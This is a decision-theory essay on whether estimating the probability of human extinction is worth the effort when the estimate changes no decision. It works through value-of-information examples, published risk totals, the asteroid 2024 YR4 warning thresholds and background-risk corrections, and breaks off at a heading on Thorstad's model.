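# Is it worth estimating the probability of human extinction if the estimate changes no decision?

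## What an extinction estimate says, and the claim that it matters only if it changes a decision

The risk analyst Seth Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, dates the scientific study of global catastrophes to the 1940s, when researchers looked at the threat from asteroids and Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear detonation might ignite the atmosphere. The field now covers natural hazards such as asteroids, comets and volcanoes, and human-made ones such as nuclear war, global warming, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. Some researchers have also published estimates of the total risk, meaning the probability of human extinction from all causes combined over a stated period. Good estimates take a lot of work, and people disagree about when that work is worth doing.

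### Endpoint, period and assumptions

Extinction is a narrower term than existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's future potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives examples in which people survive. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the whole world. Greaves also points out that only premature extinction counts as a catastrophe, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life.

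A global catastrophe is a disaster that harms civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Authors set very different thresholds for how severe it must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the death of a tenth of the world's population, roughly eighty times as many deaths. Baum tends to reserve the term for the collapse of modern global civilisation.

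Estimates differ greatly depending on whether the endpoint is catastrophe or extinction. One forecasting tournament asked about both, questioning specialists in the hazards and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave catastrophe by 2100 a 20 per cent chance and extinction 6 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

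Researchers can also easily estimate the wrong thing. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard, taking the collapse of civilisation as their minimum severity. In a reply the same year, summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum objected that most of the studies do not estimate whether the event would be that severe. For nuclear war, for example, the probability is the chance that a war happens multiplied by the chance that such a war passes the chosen threshold. If the chance of war were 1 in 10 and the chance that the war killed everyone were 1 in 100 (invented numbers), the chance of extinction from nuclear war would be 1 in 1,000. The second probability is harder to estimate because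 it depends on how survivors would cope.

An extinction probability must also be given for a stated period. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that the extinction risk from natural hazards is below 1 in 870,000 a year. For the same hazards, the upper limit is about 1 in 8,700 over a century and a little above 1 per cent over ten thousand years.

An extinction estimate also depends on what people will do in the meantime. Beard and colleagues generally read published figures as business-as-usual estimates, which assume that people will keep reducing the risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and policy, though economic development could also make global systems more fragile. An alarming estimate may also prompt people to take action that makes it wrong.

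Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a single extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. If these are unclear, two people can disagree about the number while talking about different events.

### Some published totals

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known total in *The Precipice* (2020), about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Most of that comes from the one in ten chance Ord assigns to artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human interests. Ord puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and an asteroid or comet impact at 1 in a million. These figures allow for humanity recognizing the risks and responding. Ord wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed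 business as usual.

Ord also warned that his figures are meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability" (quoted by ÓhÉigeartaigh). He added that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. On that reading, his estimate of one in ten for AI covers a range of about 3 to 30 per cent.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
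| Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 1 in 6 (17%) |
| Participants at an Oxford conference, 2008 (median) | Human extinction | Before 2100 | 19% |
| Tournament specialists (median) | Human extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters (median) | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% |

The agreement that ÓhÉigeartaigh notes between Ord's total and the 2008 result is weaker than it looks. The conference participants were estimating a narrower event than Ord over a slightly shorter period, so they were more pessimistic than he was. Ord also worked at the Oxford institute that ran the survey.

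### Credence and expected value

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses, but Rowe and Beard (2018) observe in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that human extinction has never happened, so nobody can establish its relative frequency. If it did happen, nobody would be left to count it. Observers can only look back on a history they survived, so the absence of past extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than an absence of past house fires would be. Frequencies can still help with parts of the problem, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but someone then has to judge what an impact would do to a world of farms, ports and power grids.

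The published totals therefore express credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. On the Bayesian account, a person starts from a prior belief and revises it by Bayes' theorem, which fixes how far a given piece of evidence should shift it. Some credences are still better than others. Beard and colleagues stress that people who state a credence have to give their reasons, which others can then challenge. They also caution that evidence about extinction is sparse, so the prior keeps much of its influence, whereas in most sciences enough evidence accumulates that the prior hardly matters.

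An estimate of a risk can fall without the danger itself changing. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes two reasons that extreme climate change now looks less likely. Humanity's emissions are heading for a lower path than the worst projections, partly because people acted, and this reduced the risk. Separately, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This second change lowered the estimate only because scientists learned more about how sensitive the climate already was. Research on a risk can change the estimate in this way, but it reduces the danger only if someone then acts differently.

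Expected value connects a probability with what is at stake. To calculate it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying 500 dollars, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5 dollars. For losses, Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation as

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E],

where P(E) is the probability of the event and E[L | E] the average loss if it occurs. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this year is an expected loss of about 8,000 lives. That counts only the living. Someone who also counts the generations that would never exist will reach a far larger figure, and Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a loss at all. The formula leaves that question open.

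### When the number matters

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary, Baum writes that, arguably, "quantifying the risk is important only when it affects actual decisions". An action that would reduce a risk without any downside is worth taking, whatever the size of the risk. Baum's 2019 paper gives the example of switching off the light when leaving a room, which very slightly reduces the risk from global warming, saves money and takes almost no effort. A person can decide to do this without knowing the probability of civilisational collapse.

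The claim is about how analysts should spend their time. Baum, who runs an institute that estimates extinction probabilities, does not say that they are meaningless or that the risks are small. The argument has three premises.

1. Good estimates are costly to produce.
2. Their value lies in the better choices they make possible.
3. Many choices would be the same at any plausible estimate.

If a decision would be the same under any plausible estimate of the probability of extinction, and estimates are useful only for improving decisions, then money spent on the estimate is wasted. This argument applies only to decisions of that kind, and Baum says only that there are many of them.

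The premise that good estimates take a lot of work has decent support. Beard and colleagues graded ten methods of estimation on rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness and accessibility, meaning how easily a small research group could apply them. Baum noticed that the methods that did well on the other criteria tended to do badly on accessibility. The doomsday argument, which infers humanity's prospects from our position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live, is highly accessible but scores very low on everything else. Baum's group took a more laborious approach, compiling 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, from the 1946 Azerbaijan crisis to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Judging how close each incident came to war is harder than compiling the list, and historians disagree.

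Baum observes that decision-makers often decide without any figures, and that when they do commission an analysis, they are often less interested in the numbers than in what they can learn from the reasoning behind them. This is a reason not to refine a number that nobody will use, but it also means that people can learn something from making an estimate even when the final figure changes no decision.

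The light switch illustrates the remaining premise, that many choices are insensitive to the estimate, but it is a rather favourable example because the saving on the electricity bill might justify the effort even if the climate risk were zero. Most measures against extinction cost real money and have few other benefits, so they stop being worth funding if the probability of disaster is low enough.

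### The reply from scarcity

The simplest reply is that resources are limited, so people have to compare risks. A foundation might be able to pay for asteroid detection or for defences against engineered pandemics, but not both. Each programme reduces a risk and does no harm in itself, but funding one means giving up the other, so knowing that both are good does not help the foundation choose. It might help to know that Ord rates the pandemic risk more than 30,000 times as high, although the foundation would still have to ask how much of either risk its money could remove.

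Beard and colleagues argue that people must quantify risk to set priorities for research and mitigation and to trade one risk against another. Baum had made much the same argument in 2019, saying that society needs numbers to decide how much attention and philanthropic money to give to global catastrophes relative to everything else, and whether to pursue nuclear disarmament. Nuclear weapons could make a major war less likely, through deterrence, but more severe if it happens. Disarmament could have the opposite effects, and whether it is worthwhile depends on their relative size. When announcing the 2020 reply, Baum wrote that many decisions could depend on how the risks are quantified.

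The two sides are therefore closer than the bare claim suggests. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) said in *Existential Risk Assessment* that they broadly agreed with Baum, and they asked for more attention to the context in which people make probability claims. The remaining dispute is over how many real decisions resemble the light switch and how many resemble disarmament.

The case against estimating rests on three premises: the estimate would change no decision, it takes effort to produce, and estimates are valuable only if they improve choices. The first can be tested only against particular decisions: how to divide money among causes, how much to spend on asteroids as against nuclear war, whether to permit an activity that might itself kill everyone, and how much to discount later benefits because nobody may be alive to enjoy them. The answer also depends on whether these decisions require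 the total risk or only the difference an action would make to it. The weight of the second premise depends on what the effort produces, and an estimate that is still wildly uncertain after years of work may not justify it. The theory of the value of information makes the third premise precise, but that premise would fail if estimates were also worth having for persuasion, coordination or plain understanding.

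## What an estimate is worth to someone choosing between actions

A foundation considering a programme against extinction can decide now, based on its present beliefs, or pay for research and decide afterwards. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after the research rather than now. The foundation can calculate this before the research begins by working out what it would do after each possible finding and how well that would turn out on average.

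### The formula and the theorem

Call each possible finding a signal, s, and let P(s) be the probability that the foundation now gives to receiving it. Utility, U, is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own standards. An act a has expected utility E[U(a)] on present beliefs and E[U(a) | s] once the signal s has arrived. The value of information is

Σ P(s) × max E[U(a) | s] − max E[U(a)],

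where the sum runs over all the signals and "max" picks the act with the highest expected utility. The sum is what the foundation can expect if it waits and then does whatever looks best, and the term after the minus sign is what it can expect from the best act today. The price of the research does not appear, so a study is worth buying if it costs less than this amount.

Free information never has negative value for someone who maximises expected utility and revises beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Suppose that act A looks best today and will still be available after any signal. Waiting for the signal and then doing A regardless has the same expected utility as choosing A now. If some signal would make another act better, the chooser can switch when it arrives, which raises the expected utility of waiting. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe this as comparing an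 average of maximums with a maximum of averages, and the average of maximums is always at least as large.

The informed and uninformed choices have equal expected utility when a single act is best, or ties for best, after every signal that might arrive. The philosopher Brian Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge* that the informed choice has strictly higher expected utility if there is any probability that the information will affect the decision. So Baum's claim, stated exactly, is that an estimate that could not change the choice is worth nothing to the person choosing, however much it changes what that person believes.

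The theorem assumes that utility depends on what happens, so knowing something has no value unless it leads to a different act. It therefore does not prove that estimates have no other use. Skyrms allows at the outset that knowledge may be an end in itself, then sets that possibility aside to ask about its use in decisions.

The best-known proof is in a note by the statistician I. J. Good, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on who the jockey is, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good replied that acting on the fuller evidence has the higher expected utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved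 a version in the 1920s, but his manuscript appeared in print only decades later, as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell also credits the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a similar argument about repeated bets in 1931.

### A programme with a 2 per cent threshold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units and that a programme costing 10 units would halve its probability, p. The programme would avoid an expected loss of 1,000 × p/2, or 500p, so its net value is 500p − 10, which is zero when p is 2 per cent. Two per cent is therefore the threshold probability, above which the foundation should fund the programme and below which it should keep its money. In general, the threshold is the programme's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster were otherwise certain, here 10 divided by 500.

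Now suppose the foundation is sure that p is either 5 per cent or 30 per cent. The programme's net value is 500 × 0.05 − 10 = 15 if p is 5 per cent and 500 × 0.30 − 10 = 140 if p is 30 per cent. The foundation should pay for it either way, so learning which figure is right would be worth nothing to its decision, even though the two figures for the chance that everyone dies differ sixfold. Ord's range for AI, about 3 to 30 per cent, also lies above the 2 per cent threshold.

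Research can be equally worthless when the programme is expensive. At a cost of 200 units, the threshold would be 40 per cent, and the foundation should turn the programme down whether p was 5 per cent or 30 per cent. Baum's light switch is at the opposite extreme, because flipping it takes so little effort that the threshold is close to zero.

Research has value when the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Let p be 0.5 per cent with probability 0.8 and 10 per cent with probability 0.2. If p is 0.5 per cent, the programme's net value is 2.5 − 10 = −7.5. If p is 10 per cent, it is 50 − 10 = 40. A foundation that has to decide now can expect

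0.8 × (−7.5) + 0.2 × 40 = −6 + 8 = 2

from funding the programme and 0 from doing nothing, so it should fund it. The calculation gives the same answer if the foundation simply uses its average probability, 2.4 per cent, which is just above the threshold.

If research could reveal p exactly, the foundation would fund the programme only when p was 10 per cent, and could expect

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.

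The expected value of perfect information is therefore 8 − 2 = 6 units. All of it comes from the 80% of cases in which the foundation would otherwise have spent 7.5 units on a programme it did not need (0.8 × 7.5 = 6). No study of p can be worth more than 6 units to the foundation for this decision.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study gives either a high or a low result and is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever value of p is true.

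1. The chance of a high result is 0.32. Correct high results contribute 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and false alarms contribute 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
2. After a high result the two values of p are therefore equally likely, and the programme's expected net value is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−7.5) = 16.25. The foundation should fund it.
3. The chance of a low result is 0.68. The probability that p is nevertheless 10 per cent is then 0.04/0.68, or about 5.9 per cent, and the programme's expected net value is about −4.7. The foundation should not fund it, and gets 0.
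4. On average, the foundation can expect 0.32 × 16.25 + 0.68 × 0 = 5.2. Subtracting the 2 it could expect without the study leaves 3.2.

| What the foundation learns before deciding | When it funds the programme | Expected net value | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 2 | – |
| Result of a study that is right 80% of the time | After a high result | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| The true value of p | When p is 10% | 8 | 6 |

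A less accurate study can be worthless even though its result would change the foundation's beliefs. If it were right only 55 per cent of the time, a low result would lower the average probability from 2.4 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, which is still above the threshold. The foundation would therefore fund the programme after either result. In this example, a study has value only if it is right more than four times in seven, or about 57 per cent of the time.

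### Judging the research before the result is in

The foundation has to judge a study by what it might find. Suppose it gets perfect information and learns that p is 10 per cent. It then funds the programme, as it would have done without the research, so the research changes no decision. The research was still worth up to 6 units when the foundation commissioned it, because there was a four in five chance that it would have stopped the spending. To show that the effort was wasted, a critic would have to show that the estimate could not have changed the decision, not just that it didn't.

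The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a study will improve the outcome. There is a 4 per cent chance that p is really 10 per cent and the 80 per cent study gives a low result. The foundation would then drop a programme with a net value of 40 units, and would have done better without the study. It should still accept the study if the price is low enough, because there is also a 64 per cent chance of the study saving the foundation 7.5 units. On average, the savings are 4.8 units and the losses 1.6, which gives the same net value of 3.2 units as before.

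The amount of uncertainty that research removes is a poor guide to the value of the research. The statistician Dennis Lindley measured how informative an experiment is using Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true yields one bit. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces the subject from Lindley to Morris DeGroot, who generalised Shannon's measures to reflect the losses at stake in a decision, and then to the engineer Ronald Howard. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Howard argued that how much an uncertainty matters to someone depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities. In the example above, if 5 per cent and 30 per cent are equally likely, finding out which is true yields one bit but is worth nothing. Finding out whether p is 0.5 per cent or 10 per cent yields only about 0.7 of a bit, because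 the foundation already considers the lower figure more likely, but it is worth 6 units.

Some studies are still better than others for everyone. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, someone using it can match any expected losses that the other allows. This holds whenever someone with the better experiment could imitate the worse one by adding noise. For example, a foundation with a study that is right 80 per cent of the time could produce one that is right 70 per cent of the time by rolling a die and reversing the result on a six, so it never has a reason to prefer the 70 per cent study. Blackwell proved the converse in that paper only for cases with two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein extended the proof to experiments with a finite number of outcomes,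 and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the general result that one signal is at least as good as another for every Bayesian decision-maker exactly when adding randomness to the first can generate the second.

Many pairs of studies cannot be ranked in this way, because which one is more useful depends on the decision it might inform. One study might always detect a 10 per cent risk but also give a false alarm half the time when p is 0.5 per cent. A second might never give a false alarm but miss a 10 per cent risk half the time. For the programme costing 10 units, the first study is worth 3 units and the second is worth 2. If the programme cost 20 units, the first would be worth nothing, because even after an alarm the average probability would be about 3.7 per cent, below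 the new threshold of 4 per cent. The second would then be worth 3 units.

### Choosing how much to spend

In these examples the foundation either funds the programme or does not, so many different probabilities lead to the same act. Ramsey assumed instead that people can adjust their actions by degrees. As Skyrms explains the manuscript, a graph of the best available expected utility against the probability then curves upwards everywhere. Ramsey concluded that evidence always brings a gain unless it is irrelevant to the probability. With a yes-or-no choice, the graph is made of straight lines that meet at the threshold, and evidence brings no gain if it leaves the probability on the same side of that threshold.

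Learning whether p is 5 or 30 per cent was worth nothing for the yes-or-no choice, but it becomes valuable if the foundation can choose the size of the programme. Suppose the two values are equally likely, and spending x units removes a fraction 0.05√x of the risk, so 4 units remove a tenth of it and 100 units remove half. The best budget is about 1.6 units if p is 5 per cent and about 56 units if p is 30 per cent. A foundation that does not know which is true should spend about 19 units, and can expect a net value of about 19. If it could find out first, it could expect about 29, so the information is worth nearly 10 units.

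The argument against estimating is therefore strongest for all-or-nothing actions and for actions that are obviously worth taking in full. It is much weaker when people are setting a budget. A foundation may be certain that it should spend something on preventing extinction and still use the probability to decide how much. The risk analyst Anthony Barrett has expressed Howard's approach in terms of cost-effectiveness for global catastrophes.

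### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers and space agencies have agreed in advance what they will do when the estimated probability of an asteroid impact reaches certain levels. They applied these rules in early 2025 to an asteroid named 2024 YR4, which had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA puts its diameter at 53 to 67 metres, large enough to cause localised damage. It was never an extinction risk, but the case is useful because the estimates, thresholds and responses are all on record.

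The International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide collaboration of asteroid observers and modellers, issues a warning when the probability of impact is above 1 per cent and the object is larger than about 10 metres. These criteria come from a 2017 report to a United Nations subcommittee. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies discuss missions to deal with threatening asteroids, becomes active at the same probability but only for objects larger than 50 metres, according to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*.

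A telescope in Chile first observed 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By late January, three centres that compute orbits agreed that the probability of an impact had passed 1 per cent. IAWN prepared a formal notification putting it at 1.3 per cent, which SMPAG, the space agencies' group, received on 29 January 2025. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, so astronomers could not yet tell whether it met the 50-metre criterion. SMPAG concluded that it was too early to act and decided to keep watching.

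IAWN's steering committee then decided to send another formal notice to the United Nations and the space agencies if the probability rose above 10 per cent, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1 per cent, which would be an all-clear (IAWN, 2025). It would also report the last known figure if the probability was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid went out of view around April. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent, but by 23 February further observations had brought it down to 0.004 per cent, or about 1 in 26,000.

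The different thresholds are consistent with the formula above. Sending a notice costs much less than preparing a region for an impact, so it is worth doing at a lower probability. Under these rules, the estimate's rise from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent required no new formal notice. The observations in those weeks were still worth making, because nobody knew at the time whether they would take the estimate above 10 per cent or below 1 per cent, and they eventually led to the all-clear.

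Estimates of the probability of extinction rarely come with such rules. Astronomers could also expect a few more weeks of observations to settle much of their uncertainty about 2024 YR4's orbit, whereas no one can expect that for the chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone.

### When free information can do harm

The theorem assumes, among other things, that learning does not alter the situation or the value of the outcomes. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Similarly, hearing the ending of a novel takes away the pleasure of finding out. Wheeler describes the standard Bayesian defence, which is that learning has a hidden downside in apparent exceptions like these. Once the chooser counts that downside, the information is no longer free, so the example does not contradict the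 theorem.

People must also draw the right conclusions from what they learn. Xu gives the example of a driver who sees a truck in the next lane brake and takes the chance to change lanes. The truck may have braked because a car hidden behind it is cutting in. Seeing the truck slow down can leave the driver worse off only if he ignores that possibility. Similarly, a foundation might see a low business-as-usual estimate of extinction risk, overlook the assumption that people will go on reducing the risk, and stop funding the work that keeps the estimate low.

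The theorem also depends on which theory of rational choice is correct. Skyrms shows that it fails for evidential decision theory, which values an act partly by what it indicates about the world, even when the act has no influence there. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing 1,000 dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she foresaw that he would take it alone. If he follows evidential decision theory, he takes only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. But if he could look inside first, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and that would be a sign that the closed box was empty. So he would refuse a free look. A foundation deciding whether to commission a study of asteroids has no comparable reason to refuse, since its choice is not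 a sign of how many asteroids there are.

#### Imprecise credences

A more relevant exception applies to people who cannot settle on a single probability. Evidence about extinction is so sparse that someone might reasonably say only that the chance lies between two figures. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it by a set of probabilities. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that people with imprecise credences may pay to avoid free evidence.

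Bradley and Steele use an example with two urns to show how learning something can make a probability less precise. Each urn holds ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss will select an urn, and someone will draw a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the toss, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Now suppose the bettor learns which urn the coin selected. That urn could hold any number of black marbles from zero to ten, so the chance of black widens to a range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value widens to a range from −1 to 3. This widening is called dilation.

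A bettor who follows a cautious rule called gamma-maximin chooses the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest. Before learning which urn it is, this bettor would accept the bet and expect to gain 1. After learning, the bettor would decline, because the bet's lowest expected value is then −1 and declining is worth 0. The bettor should therefore be willing to pay up to 1 beforehand to avoid being told.

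The same example applies to the programme that costs 10 units. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to develop along either of two paths, one with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and the other with none. The foundation has no idea which path is the dangerous one and will not put a probability on it. Its credence in extinction is then exactly 5 per cent, and the programme has an expected net value of 15. If the foundation learns which path the technology will take, its credence spreads to the whole range from 0 to 10 per cent, and the programme's expected net value could be anything from −10 to 40. Under the cautious rule, the foundation would then cancel the programme, so it would pay up to 15 units to avoid finding out.

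The standard defence does not work here, because learning which urn or which path it is does not change the value of any outcome. Bradley and Steele think the decision rule is at fault. They compare the imprecise bettor to a committee whose members each hold a precise credence. Each member would want the information if they could then decide alone. But the members may still vote against getting it, because they expect to disagree afterwards and know that the committee settles disagreements by looking at the worst case. Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, under which the bettor rules out an option only if another is better on every probability in the set. This rule sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence, but never requires them to. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, accepts that Good's theorem fails for imprecise credences, but argues that rational people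 can still value evidence in another sense, by deferring to the opinions they would hold if better informed.

So imprecision gives a foundation little reason to turn down a free estimate, unless it is committed to judging every option by its worst case. But the foundation cannot rely on Good's theorem to show that the estimate is worth having. Unlike in the examples above, it also cannot calculate a single value of information, because different probabilities in its set may give different values.

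#### When others react

Information can also hurt someone if other people behave differently because that person has it. Suppose that p is 10 per cent with probability 0.1 and 0.5 per cent with probability 0.9. A government that would lose 1,000 units from extinction would lose 2.75 units on average by paying for the 10-unit programme, so it will not pay. Its neighbour, which would lose 2,000 units from extinction, would gain 4.5 units on average by paying. The neighbour knows that nobody else will fund the programme, so it does. The government then gets a benefit worth 7.25 units on average without paying.

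Suppose the government openly commissions a free study that will reveal p exactly. The neighbour can see that the government will pay for the programme itself if p turns out to be 10 per cent. The neighbour can expect 10 units instead of 4.5 by leaving the matter to the government, so it withdraws its offer. The government then pays in the one case in ten where the danger is real, and can expect only 4 units, 3.25 fewer than without the study.

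Good's theorem does not cover this case. It assumes that getting the information does not change the circumstances in which the chooser will act, but here those circumstances include the neighbour's decision, which changes when the neighbour learns of the study. If the government could commission the study in secret, the neighbour would still pay for the programme and the government would be no worse off.

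## The total risk and the difference an action makes

A programme that halves the probability of extinction does more good when that probability is high, so a foundation considering one has a reason to estimate it. Suppose instead that the programme lowers the probability by 1 percentage point, whatever the starting level. If extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units, the programme is worth 10 units whether the probability is 5 per cent or 50 per cent. The foundation then needs to know how much the programme reduces the risk, but not the total risk.

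### The probability given each act

Let a be the act of funding a programme and b the act of keeping the money. Write L for the loss if everyone dies, and P(E | a) for the probability of extinction if the foundation chooses a. If the two acts differ only in cost and in their effect on extinction, the net value of funding the programme is

L × [P(E | b) − P(E | a)] − cost.

The difference in brackets is the risk reduction. The total, P(E), does not appear in the formula. It is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the foundation is to choose each act:

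P(E) = P(a) × P(E | a) + P(b) × P(E | b).

Someone could know this average exactly and still not know whether the programme does anything.

The online forum post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* applies similar reasoning to p(doom), the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The post argues that a 1 per cent chance already makes AI the largest existential risk, and that locating the figure between 1 and 99 per cent would hardly change anyone's priorities. A reader who works on setting priorities strongly disagreed, and would rather have credible estimates than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. The author replied that knowing how much people can change p(doom) is more useful. The author wrote that cutting it either from 10 to 1 per cent or from 99 to 90 per cent would multiply the expected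 value of the future by ten, so the starting point matters little.

The arithmetic is wrong, though the conclusion is partly right. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives, and count extinction as zero. Cutting the risk from 10 to 1 per cent raises the chance of survival from 90 to 99 per cent, so expected value rises by a tenth, from 0.90V to 0.99V. Cutting it from 99 to 90 per cent raises the chance of survival from 1 to 10 per cent, so expected value rises tenfold, from 0.01V to 0.10V. Both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 0.09V. Someone who maximises expected value should value the two cuts equally, because the gain from each is the difference between the expected values before and after, not their ratio.

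The two cuts would probably not be equally hard. Going from 10 to 1 per cent removes nine-tenths of the danger, while going from 99 to 90 per cent removes only an eleventh. Many safety measures are easier to describe by the share of the danger they remove. An inspection regime that halved the risk would remove 5 percentage points from a risk of 10 per cent and 49.5 from a risk of 99 per cent, so converting the share into points requires an estimate of the total risk. One commenter on the post suggested splitting p(doom) into two questions: how likely people are to survive if they do nothing about the risk, and how far sustained effort could reduce it.

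The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses only the reduction in risk to estimate the value of work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes joining the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He does not know how worried he ought to be about extinction, but he thinks that if mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1 per cent, they should, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

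That figure is a thousandth of the world's population, so the 0.1 has to mean percentage points. If mathematicians removed 0.1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, they would lower the probability by only 0.01 points and save about 800,000 expected lives. If the risk were 1 per cent, they would save about 80,000. When the reduction is in points, the total risk matters only because it limits how large the reduction can be, since nobody can take 0.1 points off a risk of 0.05 per cent. People who put the risk from AI well above 0.1 per cent can therefore accept the calculation even if they disagree about how large the risk is. But they need some reason to think that mathematicians could achieve the reduction, which Gowers only supposes. He reports Tsimerman's view that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

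Gowers had avoided reading about the subject partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He asks whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. But whether the effort would be worthwhile depends on what it could achieve. A risk of 30 per cent leaves more room for improvement than a risk of 0.3 per cent, which is a reason to look for ways to reduce it, but doesn't show that there are any.

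### Background risk

Humanity has to survive every hazard, and a programme usually addresses only one. If the hazards are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. Let h be the probability that the hazard in question would cause extinction and b the background risk, meaning the risk from everything else. The chance of survival is

(1 − h) × (1 − b).

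Reducing the hazard h by an amount d raises the probability of survival by d × (1 − b), where b is the background risk. Cutting the hazard by one percentage point therefore adds 0.9 points to the probability of survival if the background risk is 10 per cent, but only 0.1 points if it is 90 per cent, because nine times out of ten something else would then kill the people the programme saved.

For most published totals this correction is small. Ord puts the risk at one in six for all existential catastrophes and one in ten for AI. If the hazards are independent, the chance of avoiding all the others is 5/6 divided by 9/10, or about 93 per cent, so cutting the AI risk by one percentage point cuts the total risk by about 0.93 points. For engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at one in 30, the reduction is about 0.86 points. The difference between these results is far smaller than the threefold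 error Ord allows for in each of his estimates.

A programme can also have a threshold for background risk. Suppose it costs 10 units and would be worth 15 if there were no other hazards. It is then worth funding only if the chance of surviving the other hazards is above two-thirds, so background risk must be below a third. The estimates of total risk from Ord, the 2008 conference and the forecasting tournament range from 1 to 19 per cent, and background risk can't be higher than the total. A foundation that trusted any of these estimates would fund the programme, so working out which was right wouldn't change this decision.

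The correction is large for people who are very pessimistic about one hazard. Someone who thinks AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone this century should count a one-point cut in pandemic risk as only a tenth of a point off the total risk. If other people then cut the AI risk to 50 per cent, the same work on pandemics becomes five times as valuable. Programmes against separate hazards therefore increase each other's value, and funders who judge each one alone, at today's background risk, will undervalue a plan to carry out several together.

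Real hazards are not fully independent. A war between great powers could raise the risk from both nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, so people who escaped the first might be unusually likely to face the second. The right multiplier is therefore the chance of surviving the other hazards in the cases where the programme prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened. The formula also counts only survival to the end of the period, so if a programme stops an asteroid in 2040 and a pandemic kills everyone in 2090, it leaves out the fifty years gained.

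### Thorstad's model

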